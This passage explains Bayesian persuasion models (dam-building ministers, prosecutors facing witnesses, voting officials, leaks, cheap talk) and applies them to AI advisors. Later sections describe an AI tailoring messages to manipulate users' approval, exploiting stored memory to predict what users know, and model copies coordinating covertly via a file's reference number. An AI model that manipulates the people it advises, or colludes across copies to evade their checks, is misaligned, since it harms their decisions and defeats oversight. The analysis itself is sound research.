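A keen minister wants to know when the site's quality is between 0.4 and 0.5, because she would build a small dam there. Knowing this raises her average payoff by 0.005. The same report also leads her to build large between 0.56 and 0.6, where she would have preferred small, and this lowers her average payoff by 0.0048. The gain is larger than the loss, so she answers truthfully, and she builds large 44 percent of the time. A cautious minister has no use for the extra detail, since she wouldn't build anything on a site with quality between 0.4 and 0.5, and she still builds large 40 percent of the time. The average rises to 42 percent. The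 advisor couldn't achieve this by publishing both reports, because the keen minister would then see when the quality was between 0.56 and 0.6 and build small.

Asking also gives the advisor a reason to hold information back. If it couldn't ask, it could publish every detail about sites below 0.6 without making itself worse off, and both kinds of minister would be better off than under the two reports. Once it can ask, it reserves some of that detail to reward keen ministers for their answers.

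### Misreporting and then disobeying

The middle band in the cautious report seems unnecessary. The advisor doesn't want small dams, and without the band the cautious minister would still build large above 0.6. If she told the truth and followed the recommendations, she would get 0.120 on average, compared with 0.109 if she claimed to be keen and followed the keen report's recommendations. Following the recommendations would also be her best choice after telling the truth.

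But she can do both at once. She can claim to be keen, then build a small dam when the report recommends a large one and nothing when it recommends a small one, which gives her 0.123. Bergemann and Morris call this a double deviation. The advisor has to include the band from 0.56 to 0.6 to raise the value of a truthful answer to the same 0.123. Bergemann and Morris show that double deviations add no restriction when there are only two actions and two states, but that they do when a firm choosing whether to invest can also make a small investment.

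### Payoffs that an average can't summarise

The theorem also requires payoffs to be linear in the state, so that the minister needs to learn only the expected quality from a message. Suppose instead that the dam can be sound, leaky or liable to collapse, and that ministers differ in how much worse they think a collapse is than a leak. To win approval for some bad dams, the advisor can group sound dams with either leaky ones or ones liable to collapse. A strict minister may be indifferent between the two reports while a lenient one prefers the second. Kolotilin and colleagues use this kind of difference to build a mechanism that no experiment can reproduce. The problem disappears with only two states, because a single probability then describes any belief.

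Candogan and Strack (2021), in *Optimal Disclosure of Information to Privately Informed Agents*, give an exact limit on how much an advisor can gain by asking about private preferences that are independent of the state. If there are n kinds of decision-maker and the advisor's payoff is never negative, asking can multiply that payoff by at most n. This is because an advisor who doesn't ask can give everyone the report meant for the kind that contributes most to the payoff, which secures at least one nth of the total. The limit is reached in a case where everyone has the same preferences but the advisor wants each kind to take a different action. A single report leads them all to the same action, so only one kind does what the advisor wants, while asking gets the right action from every kind. This requires people to answer truthfully even though they gain nothing by it, since everyone in this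 case is indifferent between all the reports.

In a less extreme example of theirs, a seller tells a buyer about a product's quality, and the buyer buys zero, one or two units. Under the seller's best mechanism, the least enthusiastic buyers buy nothing when the quality is very low or very high. Giving these buyers the same message about the best and worst products deters more enthusiastic buyers, who would otherwise pretend to be hard to please.

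### Asking for evidence

People can have reason to lie about their evidence too. In the bank example, a depositor with good news would claim to have bad news, because the regulator would show her a test result only if she did.

In the platform example from Guo and Shmaya, the customer wants products whose quality is above 0.75. If the platform could see whether his evidence made him optimistic or pessimistic, it would tell an optimist whether the quality was above 0.42 and a pessimist whether it was above 0.625, and it would make a sale 48 percent of the time. If the platform had to ask the customer and believed his answer, optimists would claim to be pessimists to get the stricter report, and sales would fall to 37.5 percent.

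Without seeing the evidence, the platform can achieve at most about 45 percent. Under that policy, everyone buys when the quality is between roughly 0.66 and 0.88, and optimists buy whenever it is above 0.45. Each customer buys over one interval, and a more optimistic customer's interval contains a less optimistic one's. Guo and Shmaya prove that this pattern is best for the advisor in general. They compare it to a shop that sells different quantities at different prices. The customer's gain from the good products corresponds to the quantity, and his loss on the bad ones corresponds to the price. Optimists get more of the good products and accept more of the bad ones.

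They also prove that asking can't improve on this. Their reason differs from the equivalence theorem's, because here asking can produce outcomes that no experiment can. Suppose a product's quality is −1000, 1 or 10, and the advisor tells optimists only whether it is 10 and pessimists only whether it is 1. With the probabilities in their example, each group prefers its own report. If both groups saw both reports, both would buy whether the quality was 1 or 10. This arrangement therefore loses sales, so an advisor that wants sales wouldn't use it.

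The result can fail when the private information combines evidence and preferences. Guo and Shmaya's *Supplement to “The Interval Structure of Optimal Disclosure”* (2019) gives an example with three kinds of decision-maker, where the more pessimistic ones also have higher standards. Asking helps the advisor only slightly, raising acceptance from 88.53 to 88.57 percent. An advisor that can also set prices can use them to sort people. In *Optimal discriminatory disclosure* (Guo, Hao and Shi, 2025), a seller offers buyers a menu of prices and a menu of what they may learn about the product.

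### An AI that opens by asking for the user's view

An AI advisor may begin by asking what the user thinks of a proposal or what would convince her. In the yes-or-no models, asking can help the advisor only with users who answer candidly without seeing how it will use their answers. Their answers put it in the same position as an advisor that can see what they know or want.

Asking may help the advisor even if few users are candid. In the uniform example, an advisor that believes every answer gets approval half the time from users who exaggerate, which is no worse than it would do with any experiment, and three quarters of the time from candid ones. If one user in five is candid, approval rises from 50 to 55 percent. Asking is riskier for the platform, because believing every answer beats the nested intervals only if about seven in ten optimists admit to being optimistic.

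The models also assume that the user knows what the advisor would say after each possible answer. Someone talking to a chatbot usually sees only the reply to the answer she gave, so she may not know whether to overstate or understate her doubts. Overstating them would get her better information in the uniform and platform examples, but when there are three sizes of dam and the cautious report has no middle band, the cautious minister would do better to feign enthusiasm and then build small.

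## When the advisor does not know what the decision-maker may have learned

An advisor that sees the decision-maker's evidence can fit its message to her exactly. At the opposite extreme, the advisor doesn't know what she may have learned, how reliable it was, or whether she will look further after hearing the advice. It has no probabilities to average over, so the calculations for the hidden case don't apply. Researchers studying robust persuasion usually assume that such an advisor judges each policy by its worst possible outcome. If so, ignorance often forces the advisor to reveal much more. The apparent implication that a decision-maker can keep an advisor honest just by having sources it can't predict depends heavily on this worst-case assumption.

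### A prosecutor who may face a hostile witness

*Preparing for the Worst But Hoping for the Best* (Dworczak and Pavan, 2022) gives the main example in this literature. A defendant is innocent with probability 1/2, and guilty of a misdemeanour or a felony with probability 1/4 each. The judge convicts if she thinks he is at least two-thirds likely to be guilty. She gives a convicted defendant the maximum sentence, here set at 10 years, if a felony is at least as likely as a misdemeanour. If a felony is less likely, the sentence is shorter, down to a minimum, here set at 2 years, when she is sure it was a misdemeanour. The prosecutor wants the average sentence to be as long as possible.

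If the judge hears from nobody else, the prosecutor does best by saying "innocent" for half of the innocent defendants and "guilty" for everyone else. He then says "guilty" 75 percent of the time. A third of those defendants are innocent, a third committed a misdemeanour and a third committed a felony. That mix is just enough for the judge to convict and impose the maximum sentence. The average sentence is 7.5 years, three quarters of the maximum.

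Now suppose the judge may call a witness after hearing the prosecutor, who doesn't know whether this will happen, what the witness knows, or whose side the witness is on. The worst witness for him knows the truth and wants short sentences. Such a witness could reveal everything, but can do more damage by revealing very little:

1. After hearing "guilty", the judge gives each of the three possibilities a probability of one third.
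2. The witness identifies 3 in every 100 felons as felons, and otherwise stays silent.
3. The identified felons get 10 years, but they make up only 0.75 percent of all defendants.
4. For everyone else, the witness's silence is slight evidence against a felony. The judge's belief in guilt falls from 66.7 to 66.3 percent, which is below her threshold, so she acquits.

The average sentence drops from 7.5 years to about four weeks, although the witness gives only true evidence of guilt. A witness who identified even fewer felons would bring the average closer to zero, so the prosecutor's policy doesn't guarantee him any average above zero.

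He could instead reveal everything, which leaves the witness with nothing to add and makes the average sentence 3 years. No policy can guarantee more, since the witness can always reveal the truth. A better policy with the same guarantee is to admit innocence whenever the defendant is innocent and say only "guilty" otherwise. If no witness appears, every guilty defendant gets 10 years, and the average is 5. A hostile witness can't get anyone acquitted, because the judge knows that everyone called "guilty" is guilty. At most, the witness can reveal which crime each defendant committed, which brings the average back to 3.

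| Prosecutor's policy | Average sentence with no witness | Average sentence with the worst witness |
|---|---|---|
| Call half of the innocent "guilty" | 7.5 years | 0 |
| Reveal everything | 3 years | 3 years |
| Reveal innocence, group the two crimes | 5 years | 3 years |

In Dworczak and Pavan's model, the advisor first discards every policy that falls short of the best available guarantee. From the remaining policies, it picks the one that does best if its own guess about the decision-maker's information is right. Dworczak and Pavan call this policy a robust solution.

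### Which facts the advisor has to separate

Their separation theorem states which facts an advisor of this kind can group together in one message. Let V(μ) be the advisor's payoff when the decision-maker holds belief μ and settles any tie against it. Let V_full(μ) be its average payoff if she starts from μ and then learns the truth. The advisor can group a set of states B only if

V(μ) ≥ V_full(μ) for every belief μ that rules out everything outside B.

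The advisor cannot group possibilities together if any belief about which one is true would give it less, on average, than revealing the truth. This holds even if the advisor's own message would never produce that belief, because an outsider can add a disclosure that sometimes leads the decision-maker to it and otherwise reveals the truth. For example, a judge who is 90 percent sure of innocence acquits, but if she learned the truth she would convict one time in ten. The prosecutor therefore has to separate innocence from guilt. He can group the two crimes because no belief about which one a guilty defendant committed gives him less than the truth would. After making the required separations, the advisor solves the ordinary persuasion problem using only the groupings that remain.

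An advisor can be robust without disclosing everything, even if the decision-maker may learn the truth anyway. If revealing the truth is the worst an outsider can do to the advisor, the advisor loses nothing by staying silent. It has to disclose information itself only where a partial disclosure by the outsider would hurt it more than the whole truth. Dworczak and Pavan show this with a seller whose good is worth a fixed amount D more to the buyer than to him. He has to separate qualities more than D apart, since grouping them could leave him unable to sell the better ones, but he does best to group qualities closer than that.

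Robustness sometimes requires no change in the advisor's policy. Suppose someone advises a monopolist about the most a buyer would pay, with the aim of getting the buyer a good deal. If the monopolist knew the exact figure, it would charge that price and the buyer would gain nothing. No outside disclosure can be worse for the buyer than that, so the ordinary best policy is already robust.

In the dam and bank examples, though, there are only two states, and the advisor has to reveal which one is true. The minister's approval rate falls from 60 percent to 30. The depositor's payoff rises to 0.45, well above what she gets with a signal that is right 70 percent of the time, whether or not the advisor sees it. The online platform could tell customers only whether a product's quality is above 0.75, which cuts sales from 45 percent to 25. It would have to do this even if its guess about their evidence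 were exactly right.

This favours the decision-maker only to a degree, for two reasons. A robust policy can reveal different information from the ordinary one, not strictly more. And the result that it is never strictly less informative holds only if an outsider can respond to the advisor's message. If the outside evidence is already fixed, Dworczak and Pavan find that the ordinary policy can be more informative. So it matters to the minister whether the advisor is worried about a second engineer she might call in later or about a report already in her files.

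### How much ignorance it takes

*Robust Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* (Hu and Weng, 2018) varies how much the advisor knows about what the decision-maker may have learned. The advisor knows the range of beliefs the decision-maker could hold after seeing her own evidence, but not how likely each belief is. It chooses the policy with the best worst-case outcome.

If the decision-maker's evidence could have led her to any belief, full disclosure is optimal. She may already know the truth, and then nothing the advisor says will change her decision. By revealing the truth, the advisor guarantees itself the payoff it would get in that case. Other policies may do equally well. For example, if knowing the truth always leads her to the action the advisor likes least, the advisor can just as well stay silent.

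When the range is narrow, the advisor can do almost as well as if the minister had no evidence, but it has to change its rule. In the dam example, the ordinary rule raises the minister's belief from 30 percent to exactly 50. If her own evidence has lowered her belief to 29 percent, the same message raises it only to 48.8, and she rejects the dam. The advisor therefore needs a safety margin. The table applies Hu and Weng's solution for two states and two actions to the dam, with the minister's payoffs unchanged.

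| Beliefs that the minister's evidence could leave her with | Unsound dams the advisor recommends | Approval rate | Minister's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% only (no evidence) | 43% | 60% | 0 |
| 29% to 31% | 41% | 59% | 0.01 |
| 25% to 35% | 33% | 53% | 0.07 |
| 10% to 100% | 11% | 38% | 0.22 |
| 0% to 100% | None | 30% | 0.30 |

In every row, the advisor uses the rule that would just convince the most sceptical minister in the range. What helps the minister is the possibility that her evidence is very unfavourable. A little doubt about what she has read is worth almost nothing to her. (When the starting belief is near the top of the range, the best policy is different. The advisor may give up on the most sceptical ministers, much as the regulator does with its soft test.)

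The advisor usually loses just as little when it is slightly unsure of the decision-maker's preferences. Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky (2026), in *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences*, study an advisor that is slightly unsure of her payoff from every action. They prove that for almost all payoffs, the advisor still gets nearly what it would get if it knew those payoffs exactly.

In their counterexample, a job candidate, who is as likely to be qualified as not, chooses which people will write her references. A long-term contract is worth 1 to her and a short-term one 0.1. The recruiter rejects a candidate he knows to be unqualified, and is almost indifferent between the two contracts for one he knows to be qualified. If he is exactly indifferent and gives her the long-term contract, honest references earn her 0.5 on average. If he prefers the short-term contract even slightly,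 no references can get her the long-term one, and her average payoff stays below 0.1. A candidate who plans for the worst therefore gives up on the long-term contract and uses mildly flattering references to win the short-term one more often. If the long-term contract was available after all, she gets at least 0.4 less than she could have. With honest references, her average payoff is always less than 0.1 below the best she could have done.

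### Hedging instead of disclosing

The advisor moves towards full disclosure only when it doesn't know the decision-maker's evidence. If it instead doesn't know her starting beliefs or her standards, it tends to choose messages that allow for several possibilities.

*Persuasion with unknown beliefs* (Kosterina, 2022) studies an advisor that knows only a minimum probability that the decision-maker gives to each state. With two states, the advisor designs its rule for the most sceptical starting belief. With more states, there may be no single most sceptical belief. Suppose quality is 0, 1 or 2, and the decision-maker approves if she expects at least 1.6. She may rule out 0 and think 1 and 2 equally likely, or rule out 1 and think 0 and 2 equally likely. If one message has to convince her either way, the advisor can send it every time the quality is 2, two thirds of the time when it is 1, and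 a quarter of the time when it is 0. In the general model, the advisor recommends approval at a quality w below the required quality w* with probability c/(w* − w), where c is a constant. It may also give up on some of these qualities and never recommend approval at them.

An advisor that knew the decision-maker's starting belief, and shared it, would recommend every project above some quality cutoff and no others. An advisor that doesn't know her starting belief recommends more kinds of bad project, but recommends each kind less often. In Kosterina's trial example, the judge may convict some completely innocent defendants whom she would always have acquitted if the prosecutor had known her beliefs.

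An advisor's ignorance of the decision-maker's beliefs can therefore help or hurt her. Greater ignorance makes the advisor recommend each bad project less often, but it can also lead the advisor to recommend bad projects it otherwise wouldn't. The second effect can outweigh the first, leaving both of them worse off. Kosterina still finds that the decision-maker strictly prefers an ignorant advisor to one that knows her beliefs perfectly, and suggests that courts might delay telling prosecutors which judge they will face, or pair them with judges they haven't worked with.

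In Sapiro-Gheiler (2023), *Persuasion with Ambiguous Receiver Preferences*, the advisor knows the average standard but not how standards vary. Suppose ministers require, on average, 50 percent certainty that the dam is sound. Under the best policy, the advisor admits 40 percent of the time that the dam is unsound. The rest of the time, the advisor's messages leave ministers with beliefs that it is sound spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. This guarantees a 30 percent approval rate. Full disclosure would guarantee only 15 percent, because half of the ministers might be impossible to convince.

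If the advisor doesn't know even the average, planning for the worst case doesn't help it choose a policy. Every minister might be impossible to convince, so all policies guarantee the same payoff of zero. In *Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion*, Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2021) instead have the advisor choose the policy with the smallest maximum regret. Regret is the payoff the advisor could have had if it had known the decision-maker's preferences, minus the payoff it gets.

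If the advisor knows how the decision-maker ranks the states, it can keep its regret to at most 1/e, or about 37 percentage points of approval, however many states there are. If it doesn't know the ranking, its regret can reach at least 98 points with 10,000 possible states, because the state she likes best may be hidden among others she would never accept, and the advisor can't tell which to group it with.

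For the dam, the regret-minimising advisor varies the strength of its recommendation at random. A favourable message can put the belief of a minister who has no report anywhere between 30 and 82 percent, and she can see how strong the message is. If she requires a belief of 50 percent to approve, she approves 23 percent of the time. Her average payoff is then 0.06, which is more than the zero she gets from an advisor that knows her standard but far below the 0.30 she would get from full disclosure.

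This advisor also admits that a dam is unsound less often than a well-informed one does. It sends a favourable message of some strength for 47 percent of unsound dams, compared with 43 percent under the ordinary rule. Parakhonyak and Sobolev (2025) find this pattern in *Persuasion without Priors* when the advisor may also be unsure of the decision-maker's starting belief and of the true odds. A little uncertainty makes a regret-minimising advisor more truthful, but enough of it can make the advisor lie more often than one that knows everything about the decision-maker.

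### Whether unpredictable sources discipline an advisor

Dworczak and Pavan show that, under mild conditions, the robust policy is the best choice for an advisor that puts enough weight on the worst case and the rest on its own guess about what the decision-maker knows. One can read the weight on the worst case as the probability that the decision-maker has access to a hostile source.

In the dam example, the advisor puts weight λ on the case where there is a hostile source. The ordinary rule wins approval 60 percent of the time without a hostile source and can fail completely with one, so it is worth 0.6(1 − λ). Full disclosure is always worth 0.3, and no policy in between beats both. The advisor therefore keeps the ordinary rule until λ reaches one half, then reveals everything. If the minister required 90 percent certainty, the advisor would switch at a weight of just 10 percent. In general,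 the advisor switches when λ reaches one minus the minister's threshold, because a higher threshold reduces the ordinary rule's advantage over full disclosure.

Most outside sources are also much less dangerous to the advisor than a hostile witness. Suppose the minister has no report, but after hearing the advisor she may call an independent engineer who is right 80 percent of the time. If the advisor knows the chance that she will call, and it is below 75 percent, the advisor's best rule doesn't change, and it still recommends 43 percent of unsound dams. At a 50 percent chance, her average payoff rises from zero to 0.09 and her approval rate falls from 60 to 45 percent. Both changes come entirely from what the engineer tells her, because the advisor reveals no more than before.

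Unpredictable sources therefore give an advisor reason to be honest only if it treats them as something close to a worst case. An advisor that has a probability for each possible source can average over them, which returns it to the hidden case. Babichenko and colleagues similarly point out that if the advisor has probabilities over what the decision-maker might want, the problem becomes an ordinary persuasion problem again.

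Standard reinforcement learning is one reason to expect AI advisors to average over what a user may know. It raises a model's average reward over its training conversations, so a rare failure counts only in proportion to its frequency. Suppose approval earns the reward and one simulated minister in twenty has a source that defeats the ordinary rule. That rule still wins approval 57 percent of the time, against 30 percent for full disclosure. If the people in the training conversations hardly ever check, training does almost nothing to make the model allow for those who do. Files and stored memory also help the advisor narrow down what a user may have read, which moves it up the table of belief ranges. Algorithms that learn from her past choices can reduce its ignorance further.

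Other training methods could instead approximate the worst-case objective. A second system could search for the outside evidence that most damages each recommendation, and the model's reward could depend on how well it does against that evidence. Large penalties would deter bad recommendations even from an advisor that maximizes its average reward. Suppose an advisor that recommends an unsound dam is exposed with probability k, and then loses the equivalent of c approvals. The recommendation gains it one approval and loses it kc on average, so it stops making such recommendations once kc is above 1. A 5 percent chance of exposure is enough if the penalty is worth more than 20 approvals. This requires someone to find out that the dam was unsound and trace the recommendation back to the advisor, and the people who set the reward must care about the result.

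An advisor's confidence in its user model can have these effects even when it is unjustified. Suppose the advisor is certain that the minister's belief is 30 percent, but an unfavourable briefing has lowered it to 25. The ordinary rule's "approve" message then raises her belief only to 44 percent, so she rejects every dam, including the sound ones, and gains nothing from the advisor's information. Unless those rejections affect its training or its model of her, the advisor has no reason to give her stronger evidence next time.

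## Several decision-makers: private messages, public messages and leaks

An advisor often speaks to more than one person, as when a single AI model briefs every member of a cabinet. The advisor can give everyone the same message (public persuasion) or each person a message that the others don't see (private persuasion). In some papers about a single decision-maker, these terms instead refer to whether the message depends on what she reports about herself.

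A decision-maker can also check advice by asking her colleagues what the advisor told them. But the advisor sent those messages, so it knows what each one would reveal to her, and it may be unsure only about who talks to whom.

### Three officials

Suppose three officials vote on a project, which goes ahead if at least two approve. The project is good with probability 1/3, and each official approves it if she thinks it is at least 50 percent likely to be good. An advisor wants approval whether or not the project is good. The officials know the advisor's rule for choosing messages, apply Bayes' rule and have no evidence of their own.

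With a public message, the advisor's best rule is like the prosecutor's. It says "approve" for every good project and half of the bad ones, which is the most it can recommend while still convincing the officials. The approval rate is 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.

With private messages, the advisor still tells all three officials to approve every good project. For three quarters of bad projects, it picks two officials at random, tells them to approve, and tells the third to reject. For the remaining quarter, it tells everyone to reject. Each official still hears "approve" for half of the bad projects, so the message is as convincing as before, but the approval rate rises to 1/3 + 2/3 × 3/4 = 5/6. No rule can do better, because each official can hear "approve" for at most half of the bad projects. That gives the advisor at most 1.5 votes per bad project on average, and each approval takes two, so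 at most three quarters of bad projects can be approved.

The table also shows the officials' average payoff if they gain 1 from approving a good project and lose 1 from approving a bad one.

| What the officials hear | Approval rate | Officials' payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| One public message | 2/3 | 0 |
| Private messages | 5/6 | −1/6 |
| Private messages, which they unexpectedly compare | 1/3 | 1/3 |
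| Messages from an advisor that expects them to compare | 2/3 | 0 |

Private messages leave the officials worse off than no advice, which couldn't happen to an official deciding alone. Each official's vote still matches the facts as often as it would without advice, but the loss comes from how the votes combine. Good projects get three votes, though two are enough to pass, while bad projects get exactly two or none, so every vote for a bad project helps it pass.

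The advisor has to coordinate its messages to achieve this. If it decided separately for each official whether to recommend a bad project, the approval rate would be 2/3, the same as with a public message. *Persuading Strategic Voters* (Kerman, Herings and Karos, 2020) gives a similar example with the prosecutor's odds. A public message again succeeds 60 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for independent private messages and 75 percent for coordinated ones.

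Copies of an AI model could coordinate in this way without communicating. If they all read the same project file, they could use an irrelevant detail in it, such as the reference number, to pick the same two officials in every conversation. This would work only if the officials couldn't tell from that detail whom the model had picked.

### When separate messages help the advisor

The voting rule matters a great deal. Kerman and Tenev (2024), in *Pitfalls of Information Spillovers in Persuasion*, give the highest approval rate that private messages can achieve when each of n people requires a belief of 50 percent and k of them must approve. If p is the starting probability that the project is good, and p is below one half, the rate is

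min{(1 + n/k)p, 1}

With private messages, the approval rate for the three officials is 1 if a single approval is enough, 5/6 if two are needed and 2/3 if all three are. A public message achieves 2/3 in every case, so private messages have no advantage under a unanimity rule. Under majority rule, their advantage grows with group size. With nine members and five votes needed, the approval rate is 14/15.

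Arieli and Babichenko (2019), in *Private Bayesian persuasion*, work out the advisor's best rule for more general goals. For example, the advisor may value each approval for its own sake, as a seller does. If the first approval it gets is worth 3, the second 2 and the third 1, it should spread its average of 1.5 votes per bad project as evenly as it can across projects. It then persuades one official half of the time and two the other half, which is worth 4 on average. A public message persuades all three half of the time and is worth 3 on average. If the values are 1, 2 and 3 instead, the public message is still worth 3, but spreading the votes is worth only 2.

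Bergemann and Morris summarise the general result by saying that public messages are best when approvals are worth more together, and private messages are best when each further approval is worth less. The claim about public messages holds when officials are equally hard to convince. If they differ, the advisor gains by treating them differently even when approvals are worth more together. It ranks the officials from easiest to hardest to convince, and whenever it recommends a bad project to one of them, it also recommends that project to everyone who is easier to convince.

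Arieli and Babichenko assume that each person's payoff depends only on the facts and her own choice. Bergemann and Morris show what changes when it also depends on other people's choices. They add a second firm to their investment example, in which good and bad conditions are equally likely. Suppose a firm that invests gains 0.4 in good conditions and loses 1 in bad ones. The government wants as much investment as possible but doesn't mind whether the firms invest at the same time.

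If each firm gets an extra 0.1 when both invest, the government should send both the same public message. Each firm then invests 56 percent of the time in bad conditions, compared with 50 percent if the government never recommends investment to both at once in those conditions. If each firm loses 0.1 when both invest, the government should never recommend investment to both at once in bad conditions. Each firm then invests 30 percent of the time in those conditions, compared with 27 percent under a public message. A minister who will fund a project only if her colleagues do is like a firm in the first case, so an advisor that wants her to fund it has reason to brief the cabinet together.

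A public message can also exploit differences in what people want. Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti (2020), in *Public Bayesian Persuasion*, describe an election in which a candidate's position is equally likely to be A, B or C, and each of three voters likes a different one. A voter who votes for the candidate gains 1 if he holds the position she likes and loses 1 if he doesn't. Voting for his rival always costs her 1/4. If the voters know nothing about his position, all three prefer the rival. If they know his position, two of the three still do. But if his campaign truthfully and publicly rules out one of the two positions he doesn't hold, chosen at random, he always wins. For example, if it announces "not A", the voters who like B and C each see an even chance that he agrees with them, so both vote for him. The voters can't help each other by sharing what they were told, because they all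 heard the same message.

### Reasoning about the deciding vote

The three-official example assumes that each official votes for what she thinks is best given her own message. A more strategic official would consider when her vote can change the outcome. If she hears "approve" and the project is good, the other two also vote to approve, so her vote can matter only if the project is bad. She should therefore vote against it, even though it is 50 percent likely to be good given her message. Kerman, Herings and Karos point out this problem, which political scientists call the swing voter's curse.

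They then look for the advisor's best rule when officials must have no reason to vote against their own messages. Unless the vote has to be unanimous, this rule ensures that nobody ever casts the deciding vote. With three officials, the advisor has to persuade all of them or none, which returns the approval rate to 2/3. In a larger group, it only needs to persuade one more member than the vote requires. With nine members and five votes needed, it can persuade six of them on three quarters of bad projects, and the approval rate falls only from 14/15 to 5/6.

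Voters' strategic reasoning can also make things worse. According to the published version of *Persuading Sincere and Strategic Voters* (2023), the advisor's best equilibrium is one in which everyone votes to approve whatever message they receive. Unless the vote has to be unanimous, no single voter can change the result by voting differently, so no one has a reason to.

### Comparing notes

The advisor's plan fails if the three officials unexpectedly show each other their private messages. The advisor sends "reject" to at least one official when a project is bad and to none when it is good, so the officials learn which projects are good and approve only those, a third of the total. Even if only two of them compare messages, the approval rate falls from 5/6 to 1/2.

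The officials gain much less if the advisor expects them to do this. Once everyone sees every message, they all hold the same belief, and the advisor can do no better than with a public message. The approval rate returns to 2/3 and the officials' payoff returns to zero. The approval rate is also 2/3 if the advisor knows that two particular officials always talk.

Now suppose the advisor knows only the probability that all three officials will compare notes. It keeps using private messages as long as this probability is below 1/3, because the extra approvals it expects to gain outweigh what it expects to lose when the officials compare notes. As the probability rises from zero to 1/3, the officials' average payoff rises from −1/6 to zero, where it stays for higher probabilities. They do better than they would with no advisor only if they compare notes more often than the advisor expects.

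### How many leaks it takes

*Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion* (Haghtalab, Qiao and Yang, 2024) studies advisors that plan for some messages to leak. In its example, a seller has three potential buyers. The first buys whenever the seller recommends the product. The second buys on a recommendation only if the seller recommends bad products at most half as often as good ones, and the third only if the seller recommends bad products at most a thousandth as often. The seller's best private rule recommends every good product to all three. It recommends bad products to the first buyer every time, to the second buyer half the time and to the third buyer one time in a thousand.

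If the third buyer reveals that she got no recommendation, the other two know the product is bad. If the third buyer always shares her message, the seller's average payoff from a bad product falls from about 0.9 to 0.002. Sharing the first buyer's message has no effect, because he always gets a recommendation. It is therefore most useful to ask the buyer who is hardest to convince.

The seller can protect itself by withholding recommendations of good products at random, so that a missing recommendation no longer proves that the product is bad. If it withholds half of them and cuts its recommendations of bad products to a quarter, its rule still works after any single leak, and the seller earns 0.22 from a bad product. It also loses sales of good products, so the rule beats telling the truth only if bad products far outnumber good ones.

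This repair meets the stricter of the paper's two standards, worst-case persuasiveness, which requires that everyone who hears "approve" still wants to approve after seeing any k of the other messages. The other standard, expected downstream utility, allows some people to change their minds and measures only the advisor's average payoff, given the probabilities of different leaks. An advisor can meet this standard by giving no information to people whose messages would do damage if they leaked. For example, if one buyer chosen at random tells the others what she heard, a seller that never recommends anything to the third buyer keeps at least two thirds of its payoff from bad products.

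The table shows the factor by which leaks can reduce the best possible payoff of an advisor that speaks to n people. The entries omit constant multipliers.

| Which messages leak | Approvals worth more together | Each further approval worth less |
|---|---|---|
| Any k messages to each person (worst case) | 2ᵏ, up to n | k |
| k random messages to one random person | Constant | Constant |
| k random people share with each other | About k | Constant, unless k is close to n |
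| k random messages become public | k | At most k |
| k random messages to each person, drawn separately | At most 2ᵏ, up to n | At most k |

Haghtalab and colleagues prove that the advisor can't avoid the losses in the third and fourth rows of the left-hand column, but their proof covers only rules that rank people from easiest to hardest to convince.

In the worst case, each further leak can halve what the advisor achieves. In the hardest examples, a number of leaks proportional to the logarithm of the group's size removes essentially all of the advisor's gain over public messages. Ignoring constants, that is about six leaks in a group of 64. For the three officials, one leak is enough to remove the gain, because no rule that still works whichever single leak occurs wins approval more than 2/3 of the time. If people also care what the others do, the possibility of a single leak can eliminate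 almost all of the advisor's payoff.

### When more talk helps the advisor

When clients share more of their messages with each other, the seller doesn't always succeed less often. Kerman and Tenev consider nine clients who think a product is good with probability 1/3, and a seller who needs five of them to buy. If no clients talk to each other, the seller succeeds 14/15 of the time. If eight of them form four pairs that share messages, the success rate drops to 8/9. But if all nine sit in a circle and each shares with both neighbours, it returns to 14/15, because the seller can send a warning to just two adjacent clients for nine tenths of bad products. Those two and the client on either side see a warning and don't buy, while the other five see only recommendations and buy. If everyone shares with everyone, the success rate is 2/3.

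*Persuasion Gains and Losses from Peer Communication* (Kerman, Tenev and Zabarnyi, 2025) finds that extra links can also help the advisor in organisations with a clear hierarchy and in social networks where information starts with several influencers. In all these cases the advisor has to know who talks to whom.

Haghtalab and colleagues show how the advisor can use that knowledge with only three people. Two of them will approve only if they are certain the project is good, and they see each other's messages. The third is easier to convince and sees one of their messages. The advisor sends each of the first two a plus or a minus sign, using the same sign for both if the project is good and different signs if it is bad. The first two learn whether the project is good by comparing their signs. The third learns nothing from the one sign she sees, so the advisor can still recommend some bad projects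 to her. If the first two couldn't compare their signs, the advisor would do worse.

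## Advice without commitment, and whether to tell the advisor what one knows

When the advisor commits to a rule, private evidence leaves the decision-maker no worse off than having none, at least in the yes-or-no examples so far. In cheap talk, where the advisor makes no commitment, private evidence can hurt her because the advisor stays honest only if exaggerating might backfire, and her evidence can make backfiring less likely.

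### An example in which evidence does harm

*Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2024) gives an example with three states, adapted here to the dam. The right size is 0, ½ or 1, each equally likely. The advisor knows the right size but wants the minister to build that size plus ⅓. The minister and the advisor each lose the square of the difference between the size the minister builds and their own preferred size.

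If the minister has no evidence, the advisor says "zero" when the right size is 0 and "more than zero" otherwise. After hearing "more than zero", she builds a dam of size ¾. When the right size is 0, the advisor would prefer a dam of size ⅓, but it tells the truth because its loss is 0.11 from a dam of size 0 and would be 0.17 from one of size ¾. The minister's average payoff is −1/24, or about −0.042.

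Now suppose she also has a survey that gives the right size 70 percent of the time and never confuses 0 with 1. If the right size is 0 and the advisor says "more than zero", the survey usually reads 0. That reading rules out a right size of 1, so she builds only ½. The other 30 percent of the time the survey reads ½, and she builds 0.65. Both sizes are closer than ¾ to the advisor's preferred ⅓, and the advisor's expected loss from lying falls to 0.05. The advisor would now lie, so it can't give her any advice that is both useful and believable. With the survey alone, her payoff is −6/85, or about −0.071.

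| What the minister has | Her average payoff |
|---|---|
| No survey and no advice | −0.167 |
| Advice only | −0.042 |
| A survey that the advisor knows about | −0.071 |
| A survey that the advisor doesn't know about | −0.028 |

The harm arises because the advisor knows that the decision-maker has a survey. Whether the advisor also reads it makes no difference in this example, because the decision-maker gets no useful advice either way. Whitmeyer (2020), in *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?*, cites a general result by Neyman that information cannot hurt a player if the others are unaware that she has it.

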